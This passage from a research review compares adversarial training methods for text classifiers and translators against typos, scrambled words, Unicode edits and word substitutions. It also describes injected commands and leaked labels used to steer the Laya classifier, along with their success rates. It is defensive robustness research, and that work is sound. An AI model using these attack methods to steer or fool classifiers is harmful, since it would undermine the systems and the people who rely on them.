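| Gradient-chosen edits (white-box) | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Human errors, typos and scrambled words | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
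| Half white-box, half black-box | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

(The paper prints an average of 15.95 for the model with no added noise, but its six scores average 14.30.)

Black-box and white-box training protected about equally well against random edits, with scores of 32.62 and 32.72. The model with black-box training fell to 13.60 under white-box edits, while the one with white-box training scored 31.94. White-box training also did slightly better on human errors, which neither method used in training, and reduced accuracy on unaltered text less. Even for someone who expects only accidental typos, the only reason to prefer black-box training is therefore that it avoids the extra computation for the gradients.

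German and Czech show the same pattern.

| Language | Added to training | Unaltered | Scrambled words | Random edits | White-box edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Random edits | 28.27 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 | 19.45 |
| German | Gradient-chosen edits | 31.81 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 | 23.56 |
| German | Half and half | 31.54 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 | 27.82 |
| Czech | Random edits | 22.31 | 6.48 | 19.67 | 8.60 | 14.84 |
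| Czech | Gradient-chosen edits | 25.53 | 7.18 | 20.02 | 19.42 | 17.90 |
| Czech | Half and half | 25.45 | 21.39 | 18.52 | 17.03 | 19.99 |

The test favoured the white-box model. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked it on clean texts. For models with black-box training, they first added the model's own training noise to the test texts, then ran the white-box attack. They considered this fair because each model started from text like its training data, but the French black-box model therefore faced two rounds of edits. The scores before and after the white-box attack help to separate the effects of the two rounds. The black-box model fell from 32.62 to 13.60, a loss of 19 points, and the white-box model fell from 37.15 to 31.94, a loss of 5. The difference is still large, although a second edit probably does more damage to a word that already contains one.

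The attack was also the same one-shot search that the white-box model had trained against. The news classifier was tested against a beam search, which partly explains why its protection looked so much weaker.

White-box training barely helped with scrambled words. It scored 7.78 on French, compared with 6.82 for black-box training and 4.75 for training without added noise. Both methods trained on small edits, but scrambling a long word moves most of its letters, so the gradient search could not find such a string.

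The half-and-half model had the highest average in all three languages. The black-box half of its training examples consisted of human errors and scrambled words, and its advantage over the white-box model came almost entirely from the tests on those two types. On French keyboard typos, random edits and white-box edits, it scored only 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than the white-box model, which had trained on gradient-chosen edits. The two sources of examples complemented each other because they covered different strings.

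### Why random edits miss the worst cases

Checking every permitted edit shows how many weaknesses a training method has left. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this for small character-level convolutional classifiers in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They allowed at most three keyboard typos in a film-review sentence and only one possible replacement for each character. Even with these limits, one sentence had 1,436,026 altered versions.

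Random training lowers only the average loss, which a few very harmful versions barely affect. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions, and changing "seen" to "sern" made a classifier label it positive instead of negative. Suppose this were the only harmful version, with a loss of 5, and every other version had a loss of 0.05. The average would be about 0.052, so training would have almost nothing left to correct. Drawing one version at random in each of 20 epochs would give only a 0.7% chance of ever including the harmful one.

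Random draws are much more likely to include a harmful version when such versions are common. If a tenth of the 2,951 versions fooled the classifier, 20 random draws would include at least one of them 88% of the time. Random training can therefore remove widespread weaknesses but usually misses rare ones.

The type of model also affects how much a search can gain. A model that reads characters or word pieces gets a different input from each typo, whereas some models turn most misspellings into the same "unknown" input. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that these different inputs give the attacker more options to search. Random training then covers a smaller share of those options.

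In the translation study, random edits were much less efficient than gradient-guided ones when the attacker had a specific aim. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to remove one chosen word from a translation while leaving the rest intact. On French, successful gradient-guided attacks changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 7.7 for successful random ones. The gradient-guided attack also needed about 2,300 queries per sentence, compared with about 8,900 for the random one, but computing and sorting gradients made the running times comparable.

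### Why white-box training still leaves gaps

Huang and colleagues compared training on random typos with training on typos chosen by HotFlip, using the same permitted edits for both. They then tested each classifier against HotFlip and against every permitted edit. These are the results for film reviews.

| Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Under every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
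| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

After HotFlip training, the classifier's accuracy was only 4 points lower under HotFlip attack than on unaltered text, but it fell another 49 points under the exhaustive test. Testing with HotFlip alone would therefore overstate the classifier's robustness. It learned to resist the typos that HotFlip tends to find, but many others in the same perturbation set still fooled it. It was still nearly twice as robust as the classifier trained on random typos, so using gradients did help.

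The gap was much smaller on AG-News with at most two typos. HotFlip training gave 85.5% under HotFlip and 81.6% under every permitted edit, while random training gave 77.5% and 72.0%. A news article usually contains several words that indicate its topic, so two typos may leave enough of them intact, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on one word.

Huang and colleagues' own method, interval bound propagation, requires no search. It calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take over all permitted edits, passes these ranges from layer to layer, and trains on the worst output they allow. The ranges also include values that no real text would produce, which makes the training stricter than necessary and probably explains the lower accuracy on unaltered reviews. The researchers tested the method only on shallow networks and expect the bounds to be looser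 in deeper ones. Its 73.1% shows that the task was possible even though the other classifiers failed at it.

### Gradient access or search strength

These experiments don't show that a defender needs gradients, because each compares gradient-chosen examples with random ones. The white-box method therefore has both more access to the model and a stronger search. A search that measures the loss directly could find the same examples, or better ones, without gradients.

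In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) provide a way to separate the two factors. They trained character-level networks on film reviews and allowed one replacement by a neighbouring key plus one swap, deletion or insertion. Their method, A3T, handles the keyboard replacements with interval bounds and adds the other edits to the training texts. They chose the added edits with HotFlip in one version and by exhaustive search in the other. The table gives accuracy under every permitted edit.

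| Edit allowed besides a replacement | Ordinary training | Random edits | HotFlip edits | A3T with HotFlip | A3T with full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 23.0% | 28.2% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 48.7% |
| Deletion | 25.8% | 29.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Insertion | 24.4% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 44.7% | 55.2% |

Full search improved on HotFlip by 10 to 14 points. The two versions of A3T use the same bounds and permit the same edits, so the improvement must come from how each version finds the edits it adds. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by up to 3.4 points as a result. On news, where HotFlip had already left few weaknesses, full search gained at most 1 point.

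Neither version of A3T is black-box training, because calculating the bounds requires the network's parameters. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that gradients were not the best way to find the remaining edits.

The table also has a case where HotFlip training was no better than random training. With insertions allowed, the two scored 33.4% and 33.8% when tested against every permitted edit. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same classifiers with HotFlip, the scores were 70.4% and 57.0%, so testing only with the attack used in training would have suggested a 13-point advantage that did not exist. On news, HotFlip training kept a real lead of 13 to 17 points over random training, although the edits could affect only the first 30 to 35 characters of each article.

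The table below sets out what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Gradient access | Search strength | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or HotFlip replacements on news (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Embedding noise or HotFlip replacements on news (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Random or gradient-chosen edits in translation (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Changes | Changes | Same |
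| Random or HotFlip typos (Huang and colleagues) | Changes | Changes | Same |
| HotFlip or full search within A3T (Zhang and colleagues) | Changes | Changes in the opposite direction | Same |
| LEAF with one candidate or 50 | Same | Changes | Same |

Robustness improved with the stronger search in every row where only access and search changed, including A3T, where the stronger search used less gradient information. In the LEAF experiments on CLIP's text encoder, neither version used gradients, and searching 50 candidates instead of one nearly doubled the gain in robust accuracy. The type of edit also affects robustness. Embedding noise and HotFlip replacements both use the gradient, but attack success on the news classifier was 18 points higher after training on noise than after training on HotFlip replacements.

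Studies of word-level attacks on pretrained classifiers have found that a search without gradients can work well. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, trained BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa on yes-or-no questions, using synonym replacements as perturbations. Their search masks a word to measure how much the model depends on it, then tries the possible synonyms. It keeps earlier alternatives in a queue so it can return to them if a promising replacement doesn't lead to a successful attack.

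Running the search against the current model at every training step raised robust accuracy substantially on all three datasets. This took a lot of compute, since the search could run the model up to 1,000 times for each text. Examples saved from a single search before training were much less useful. Adding four to eight random synonym versions of each text worked as well or better and made training about ten times as fast. A defender without the compute to repeat the search may gain little from searching at all, though this result may not carry over to character edits, where random choices cover less of the perturbation set.

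A thorough search does not guarantee good results either. Pruthi and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews by trying every permitted one-character edit until one changed the label. The edits could affect only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. One swap lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%. After adversarial training, accuracy was 63.6% under one deletion and 50.0% under one insertion, about what guessing would achieve with two categories. Insertions were probably the hardest to resist because the attacker can choose any letter at each position. A separate model that recognised the misspelt words before they reached BERT restored accuracy under a swap to 88.3%.

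### Evidence from pretrained models

Few studies directly compare white-box and black-box fine-tuning on a pretrained classifier. None from 2025 or 2026 appears to train on the same character edits with equally strong searches and change only the access to gradients. SDBN combines gradients with character edits, and LEAF uses no gradients, but their experiments differ in model, task and attack, so comparing their published figures would not isolate the effect of gradient access.

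Papers also use "white-box" in different senses. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reserves the term for training that builds the alterations into a specific model's loss function. One of its examples adds gradient-based noise to a model that finds names in text, without creating any misspelt examples. The survey calls training black-box when a general-purpose model learns from adversarial samples. A reader looking for white-box training could therefore find methods that add noise to embeddings instead of editing characters.

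*White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) uses "white-box" in yet another way. The researchers attacked GBERT, a German version of BERT, after fine-tuning it on two collections of online comments. Their attack uses no gradients, but it is white-box because it ranks words by the model's internal attention scores, which indicate how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. It then tries character edits in the highest-ranked words to lower the model's confidence.

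| | HASOC 2019 | GermEval 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 84% | 69% |
| Attack success, word-level attack | 4.03% | 49.8% |
| Attack success, character-level attack | 73.1% | 93.5% |
| Character-level attack success after training to abstain | 1% | 11.1% |
| Character-level attack success after spelling correction | 9.5% | 5.3% |

The low figures in the last two rows are not evidence for white-box fine-tuning. In the abstaining defence, Khan and colleagues trained GBERT to put altered texts in a new "abstain" category rather than their correct one. The model can then avoid an error without deciding whether a comment is hateful. Anyone could prevent an automatic decision on a hateful comment by misspelling a few words, so a moderator would need another way to handle it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system less useful and offer spelling correction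 as an alternative, which replaces an unfamiliar word with the closest spelling in the training data, if it is close enough, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

The study also did not include black-box training for comparison, but it shows that a fine-tuned BERT model can be far more vulnerable to character edits than to word edits, although the word-level attack had to follow strict rules about meaning and grammar.

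The closest recent comparison uses models that score texts instead of classifying them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of pretrained model: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until the retriever or reranker ranks it first, or a poor answer until the reward model scores it above a good one.

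One training method used simple edits to characters and words, such as deleting a letter or duplicating a word, and another used HotFlip to swap whole tokens. The table gives the average number of steps that three attacks needed, so higher numbers mean a more robust model. Each attack had a limit of 512 steps, and a failed attack counts as 512.

| Model | Training | Attack with simple edits | Attack with HotFlip | Attack with a language model's word swaps |
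|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 |
| Retriever | Simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 |
| Retriever | HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 |
| Reranker | Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71.4 |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 226 | 258 | 76.2 |

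Training on simple edits gave the best protection against simple edits in all three models. HotFlip training gave the best protection against HotFlip in the reranker and the reward model, but the retriever resisted HotFlip slightly better after training on simple edits. Neither kind of training included the language model's word swaps, and the two gave close results against that attack. HotFlip training should have done better there if gradient access were the main advantage.

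This comparison is the most confounded, because the simple edits and HotFlip differ in model access, search strength and type of edit. The HotFlip examples contain no character edits, which alone could explain why training on them protects less against simple edits. Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller attack budget made adversarial training look more effective. Most attacks in their experiments eventually succeeded, and training mainly increased the number of steps they needed.

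As in the translation study, mixing the sources helped. When a reward model was trained on simple edits, HotFlip swaps, embedding noise and inserted sentences, simple-edit attacks succeeded 62.7% of the time and HotFlip attacks 64.7%. The lowest success rates after training on a single source were 67.0% for simple edits and 68.3% for HotFlip.

A defender with a pretrained classifier can run the missing comparison on a small scale. The defender lists the permitted character edits for each training text, then trains three copies of the classifier on edits from the same list. The first copy trains on a random edit, the second on the edit with the highest gradient estimate, and the third on the edit with the highest measured loss. The defender can then test all three on short texts by trying every permitted edit. If the third copy does at least as well as the second, the only reason to use gradients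 is to save computation.

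## Robustness to attacks not used in training

Spammers whose misspellings stop working can switch to invisible characters or synonyms, so a hardened classifier's value depends partly on whether its robustness transfers to kinds of attack not used in training. In published tests, transfer ranges from almost complete to negative, meaning that training made the classifier more vulnerable to the other attack. Transfer is also often one-way, so training on one attack may protect against a second without the reverse being true.

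### Swaps, scrambles and typos

Belinkov and Bisk trained a separate copy of their character-based translation model on each of their five kinds of noise. For each kind, they altered the whole training set once and trained only on the altered version. They also trained models on mixtures of noise. The table gives BLEU scores for French, with one of the mixtures in the last row.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Swaps | Inner scrambles | Full scrambles | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
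|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Inner scrambles | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
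| Full scrambles and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |

Training on full scrambles protected against swaps almost as well as training on swaps did (39.46 against 42.56). Training on swaps gave almost no protection against full scrambles (2.72). Some random scrambles are single swaps, but most are not. Training on inner scrambles also protected against swaps, but not against scrambles that move the first and last letters. Swap training did help against inner scrambles, probably because scrambling the middle of a short word often amounts to one swap.

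None of the three kinds of reordering helped against keyboard typos. Training on fully scrambled words lowered the typo score from 8.26 to 3.11, perhaps because the network learned to give neighbouring letters nearly equal weight whatever their order. The later translation study by Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that training on scrambled words made French keyboard typos more harmful.

The pattern was the same in German and Czech. Training on full scrambles raised the score on swaps from 9.25 to 33.44 in German and from 6.56 to 23.31 in Czech, while training on swaps raised the score on full scrambles by only about a point in each language. Training on full scrambles roughly halved the score on keyboard typos in both languages.

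Training on artificial noise did little to prepare models for real spelling mistakes. On French human errors, no model trained only on artificial noise scored above 18.71, compared with 17.42 without noise training and 36.00 after training on human errors. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% reflected pronunciation and 32% omitted letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of their artificial noise types deletes letters or respells words by sound. However, the 36.00 score may overstate the benefit of training on human errors, because the training and test errors came from the same look-up table and some misspellings appeared in both.

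Small changes to the permitted edits can also defeat a defence that corrects spelling. Abad Rocamora and colleagues placed the word-recognition model of Pruthi and colleagues in front of BERT and attacked the combination with Charmer. The attacker followed five rules: edit each word only once, keep its first letter, keep its last letter, skip words of fewer than four letters and use only lower-case English letters. Charmer succeeded on 70.34% of film reviews under these rules. When only one rule was dropped, the success rate rose to 98.58% for the first-letter rule, 93.91% for the last-letter rule and 99.22% for the rule about lower-case English letters. Dropping either of the other two rules added only about 4 points.

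### Transfer on a pretrained model

The translation models had no pretraining, which might have taught them something about misspelt words. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested transfer on RoBERTa. Their benchmark, Zéroe, contains ten ways of altering words that people can mostly still read:

- scrambling all the letters, or only the inner ones
- inserting symbols ("h}ar}m}less")
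- removing vowels ("hrmlss")
- cutting off the last letter
- joining neighbouring words
- keyboard typos
- recorded human errors
- respelling by sound
- look-alike characters

All ten attacks add random noise without using the model's outputs or parameters. Eger and Benz altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each text. They tested RoBERTa on labeling the part of speech of every word, flagging toxic comments, and classifying whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. On this last task, its accuracy was 90.41% on unaltered text. Look-alike characters in 20% of the words cut it to 53.07%, and symbols inserted in 80% of the words cut it to 34.70%, close to the accuracy of random guessing among three answers.

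The researchers then trained separate models on different kinds of noise, mixing all three strengths, and tested them on the other kinds. The table gives some of the results for sentence pairs with half the words altered. For each result in the last row, they trained on a mixture of all the kinds except the one in that result's column.

| Trained on | Full scrambles | Inserted symbols | Removed vowels | Keyboard typos | Human errors | Look-alikes |
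|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 45.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 35.3% |
| Full scrambles | 78.6% | 59.0% | 72.5% | 57.4% | 68.0% | 41.8% |
| Inserted symbols | 47.6% | 82.6% | 67.4% | 62.9% | 68.0% | 51.0% |
| Removed vowels | 48.2% | 53.9% | 84.7% | 55.6% | 62.3% | 37.9% |
| Keyboard typos | 52.6% | 69.5% | 69.7% | 83.0% | 74.3% | 45.2% |
| Human errors | 50.8% | 62.8% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 85.5% | 41.8% |
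| All other kinds | 57.5% | 74.9% | 71.0% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 48.8% |

For the five models trained on a single kind of noise, accuracy rose by an average of 28 points against that kind and 7 points against the other kinds in the table. Training on keyboard typos transferred best, with gains of 7 to 18 points on every other kind. Training on removed vowels transferred worst, and lowered accuracy on both keyboard typos and human errors. The other four models all did at least 13 points better than the model not trained on noise when vowels were missing, so transfer in one direction doesn't imply transfer in the other.

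Training on typos also improved robustness to human errors here, by almost 9 points, whereas it did not in the translation experiments. RoBERTa's pretraining may have helped, and so may the easier task, since a classifier can often choose the right label without recognizing every word. The two studies also altered different shares of the words, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered.

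When a classifier was tested on one kind of noise, training on a mixture of all the other kinds did about as well as training on the best single one. On keyboard typos, for example, training on the mixture and training on human errors alone both gave 70.7%. A mixture is therefore useful to a defender who does not know which kind of noise will transfer best to the next attack.

Eger and Benz also report average gains over all their attacks, as percentages of RoBERTa's original score on unaltered text.

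| Task | Same noise in training and test | All other kinds in training | One different kind in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Sentence pairs | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Toxic comments | 12 | 9 | 7 |

The last figure for sentence pairs is lower than the average of 7 points above partly because cut-off endings, joined words and respelling by sound transferred very little. Even when the average change is close to zero, training on one kind of noise can lower accuracy on another. With half the words altered, the part-of-speech model trained on scrambled words tagged 39.12% of words correctly when the test inserted symbols, compared with 46.91% without noise training. Training on symbols likewise lowered accuracy on scrambled words, from 58.14% to 54.04%.

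The results on toxic comments probably overstate how well training on one kind of noise protects against others. Eger and Benz scored this task by how well the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training on any kind of noise raised the score on unaltered comments from 0.93 to between 0.96 and 0.98, so it also made the classifier better in the absence of an attack. Respelling by sound changed few words, yet training on it raised the score on comments half-altered with look-alike characters from 0.64 to 0.71. A control trained on extra unaltered comments would have shown how much of these gains came from the noise.

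### Character noise and unseen Unicode edits

*Antares-Smaug* includes such a control. Its model, Laya, is a text classifier whose categories come with the input. Laya receives a text, a question and a list of named options with short descriptions, and returns a probability for each option. It uses ModernBERT-large, a recent encoder in the BERT family, and has 421 million parameters. The researchers attacked it on 566 synthetic items that language models wrote and labelled. Each item has three to twelve options, and one task is to classify the sentiment of a customer's message.

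The researchers fine-tuned the public version of Laya on 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. In the control, the extra examples were unaltered copies of existing ones. In the other models, they were the same copies with attacks added. Four models each trained on a single family of attacks:

- **Commands:** a sentence telling the model which option to choose.
- **Leaked labels:** the name of an option in a form such as "Label: neutral".
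- **Character noise:** typos, capitals, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, which are invisible on screen.
- **Filler:** irrelevant standard text before or after the message.

The researchers left other attacks out of training, including newly worded injections (sentences meant to steer the answer) and twelve Unicode edits such as soft hyphens, full-width letters and Greek look-alikes. The table shows each model's attack success rate minus the control's, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean better protection.

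| Trained on | Same family | New injections | New Unicode edits | New filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | −22.1 | −30.0 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| Leaked labels | −19.2 | −29.1 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| Character noise | −5.8 | −4.5 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| Filler | −8.9 | −15.8 | −1.8 | −7.7 |

New injections succeeded on about 34% of items on average against the control, and training on commands reduced that rate to almost zero. The new Unicode edits had about the same success rate against the control, but training on character noise lowered it by only 3.7 points. Training on character noise also raised the success rate of new filler by 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.4). Accuracy on unaltered items hardly changed.

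Each model was trained with one random seed. Two runs of a similar model differed by 1.1 points per family on average, so the 3.7-point improvement is probably real, though small. Training on all four families together did no better against the Unicode edits, with a reduction of 3.0 points. According to the paper's abstract, this model reduced the success of character edits from 25% to 20%, but those figures are averages that also include filler.

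Training on character noise gave little protection even against attacks of the same family, whereas models in Zéroe gained 20 points or more against the noise they had trained on. One likely reason is that Laya was trained on only 761 altered examples, covering several types of edit, while Eger and Benz used 550,000 sentence pairs. The paper therefore shows that training on a small amount of character noise protects poorly, but does not establish what a larger amount would do.

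The Unicode edits also varied greatly in strength. Against an earlier fine-tuned version of Laya, full-width letters turned 71% of correct answers into errors, while a control character that reverses the direction of text did so for 2.6%. Across 16 character edits, those that added more tokens generally turned more correct answers into errors (rank correlation 0.96).

Cleaning the text worked much better than training on noise. The researchers wrote one cleaning program based only on the attack families available for training. Its changes included removing zero-width spaces and converting Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters. It cut the success rate of the new Unicode edits against the earlier version of Laya from 34.9% to 23.7%. A second program, which removed or converted a much wider range of characters, cut the rate to 1.5%. Neither program changed overall accuracy on unaltered items.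 The researchers knew which attacks they would test when they wrote the second program, so its result is optimistic for an attack nobody anticipated.

Even the strong transfer between injected sentences looks weaker against a persistent attacker. After training on all four families, unseen attacks on the text or the options succeeded 5.3% of the time on average, but an attacker who could try all 34 on each item and keep the best would succeed on 57.9% of items.

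### From characters to words and back

Abad Rocamora and colleagues directly tested whether robustness transfers between character edits and word substitutions. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 for one epoch with the TRADES loss, using Charmer to find the altered texts for five models and TextGrad for another five. TextGrad is a word-level attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. Charmer could make one edit per text, while TextGrad used its recommended settings. The researchers then attacked the models with one Charmer edit and with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms.

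| | Ordinary training | Charmer training | TextGrad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 92.43% | 87.20% | 80.94% |
| Attack success, one character edit | 64.02% | 20.34% | 67.34% |
| Attack success, word substitutions | 95.16% | 95.17% | 71.36% |
| Robust accuracy, one character edit | 33.3% | 69.5% | 26.4% |
| Robust accuracy, word substitutions | 4.5% | 4.2% | 23.2% |

(The robust accuracies follow from the rows above them.)

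Each method protected only against the kind of edit used in its training. Charmer training cut the success rate of character edits by more than two-thirds but left the success rate of word substitutions unchanged. TextGrad training reduced the success rate of word substitutions by 24 points but did not protect against character edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues go further and conclude that TextGrad training weakened BERT's resistance to character edits. The attack success rate rose by 3.3 points, but it varied by 4.87 points between the five runs, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Robust accuracy fell by more, from 33.3% to 26.4%, mainly because TextGrad training made BERT less accurate on unaltered text. If the attack success rate had stayed at 64.02%, robust accuracy would still have fallen to 29.1%.

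The word-level test may also have been too hard to reveal a small benefit from Charmer training. TextFooler defeated ordinary BERT on 95% of the reviews and changed about 17 characters in each on average, whereas the character attack could make only one edit. A limit of one or two replaced words would have made an improvement easier to see. The different budgets also complicate the comparison of accuracy on unaltered text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that resistance to character edits conflicts less with ordinary accuracy than resistance to word replacements does, but Charmer training also involved much smaller changes.

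Charmer training and TextGrad training differ in both the type of edit and access to the model (Charmer training is black-box and TextGrad training is white-box), so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The type of edit is the simpler explanation, since each model resisted the kind of edit used in its training.

Robustness may have transferred slightly in other experiments. When Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on DeepWordBug examples, it became slightly more robust to word-level attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained rerankers and reward models with HotFlip, which helped them resist simple edits, including duplicating whole words.

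### Different sources of synonyms

Protection against word substitutions can transfer well between attacks that choose their substitutes in different ways. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) attacked some of the training texts, then trained the classifier with an added penalty for any difference between its internal features for a batch of altered texts and those for a batch of unaltered ones. In the main version, this penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of the two sets of features after a mathematical transformation.

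They tested four attacks, each with a different source of substitute words. PWWS uses WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. TextFooler uses word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms together, BERTAttack uses BERT's predictions for a hidden word, and TextBugger uses GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The table gives BERT's robust accuracy on film-review sentences.

| Training | PWWS | BERTAttack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
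|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler examples, no MMD penalty | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| PWWS examples with MMD | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| BERTAttack examples with MMD | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler examples with MMD | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| TextBugger examples with MMD | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

With the MMD penalty, it hardly mattered which attack had produced the training examples. Robust accuracy under TextFooler was between 38.2% and 40.0% in all four cases, and the model trained on TextFooler examples was not the most robust. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 86%. Without the penalty, adding TextFooler examples to the training data gave BERT no protection, even against TextFooler, so the penalty seems to have been essential.

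The gains were larger on RoBERTa. Its robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to between 46.2% and 55.6%, depending on the training attack. Adding TextFooler examples without the penalty raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy slightly, from 12.0% to 21.4% under TextFooler and from 5.0% to 9.0% under TextBugger.

These results are the best evidence here that training against one attack can protect against others, but all four attacks replaced words. Although the original TextBugger also misspells words, Formento and colleagues list it in this comparison as a source of GloVe substitutions, so its results don't show protection against character edits. A direct test would train with the MMD penalty on word substitutions and attack with Charmer, or do the reverse.

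### Larger models and other languages

Laya (421 million parameters) and the BERT and RoBERTa models in these tests are much smaller than current chat models. A larger model might recognise more misspellings because it has seen more text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked versions of BERT and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) that had no adversarial training, which gives some idea of the effect of size. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews (SST-2), pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI) and pairs of statements (RTE).

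| Dataset | DeepWordBug on BERT | DeepWordBug on Llama 2 | Charmer (*n* = 1) on BERT | Charmer (*n* = 1) on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.39% | 50.82% | 100% | 95.47% |
| QNLI | 71.57% | 49.93% | 94.69% | 93.51% |
| RTE | 65.67% | 50.97% | 89.55% | 97.10% |

DeepWordBug, which picks its typos at random, was considerably less successful on Llama 2 than on the smaller BERT, while Charmer, which searches for harmful typos, was about as successful on both. A defender who tested a large model only with weak attacks might therefore think its size had made it robust. The comparison is imperfect because BERT had been fine-tuned on each task while Llama 2 answered from a prompt, and because Charmer used a shortcut on Llama 2 to save computation. Newer models may also behave differently from Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

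These figures do not show whether robustness transfers better when the adversarially trained model is larger. Testing this would require a table of training and test attacks, like the ones above, with the same data for a small and a large version of one model.

Evidence from other languages is also limited. The French, German and Czech texts in the translation experiments all use the Latin alphabet. In *Antares-Smaug*, adding non-English examples to Laya's training left the success rate of the Unicode edits at 34.9% and slightly increased the success rate of character noise, from 19.1% to 21.5%. Those examples added languages but no new noise, so they do not test whether training on noise in one script helps against noise in another. Results from English may not carry over to Chinese, because a single Chinese character is often a whole word, and replacing it can change the meaning of the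 text.

### Results by model

The table puts the main results side by side. The measures differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Trained on | Tested against | Model | Without this training → with it | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scrambles | Swaps | Character-based translator, French | BLEU 10.52 → 39.46 | Strong |
| Swaps | Full scrambles | Character-based translator, French | BLEU 1.71 → 2.72 | Almost none |
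| Full scrambles | Keyboard typos | Character-based translator, French | BLEU 8.26 → 3.11 | Negative |
| Scrambles and keyboard typos | Human errors | Character-based translator, French | BLEU 17.42 → 18.71 | Almost none |
| Keyboard typos | Human errors | RoBERTa, sentence pairs | Accuracy 65.6% → 74.3% | Partial |
| Removed vowels | Keyboard typos | RoBERTa, sentence pairs | Accuracy 60.2% → 55.6% | Negative |
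| Character noise | New Unicode edits | Laya (ModernBERT-large) | Attack success down 3.7 points | Slight |
| Character noise | New filler | Laya (ModernBERT-large) | Attack success up 6.2 points | Negative |
| Injected commands | Newly worded injections | Laya (ModernBERT-large) | Attack success down 30.0 points | Strong |
| Single character edits (Charmer) | Word substitutions (TextFooler) | BERT, film reviews | Attack success 95.16% → 95.17% | None |
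| Word substitutions (TextGrad) | Single character edits (Charmer) | BERT, film reviews | Attack success 64.02% → 67.34% | None |
| TextFooler substitutions, with MMD | TextBugger substitutions | BERT, film reviews | Robust accuracy 5.8% → 28.6% | Strong |

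## Why robustness to one perturbation often fails to transfer

Four explanations could account for failed transfer, and several may apply to the same classifier.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence |
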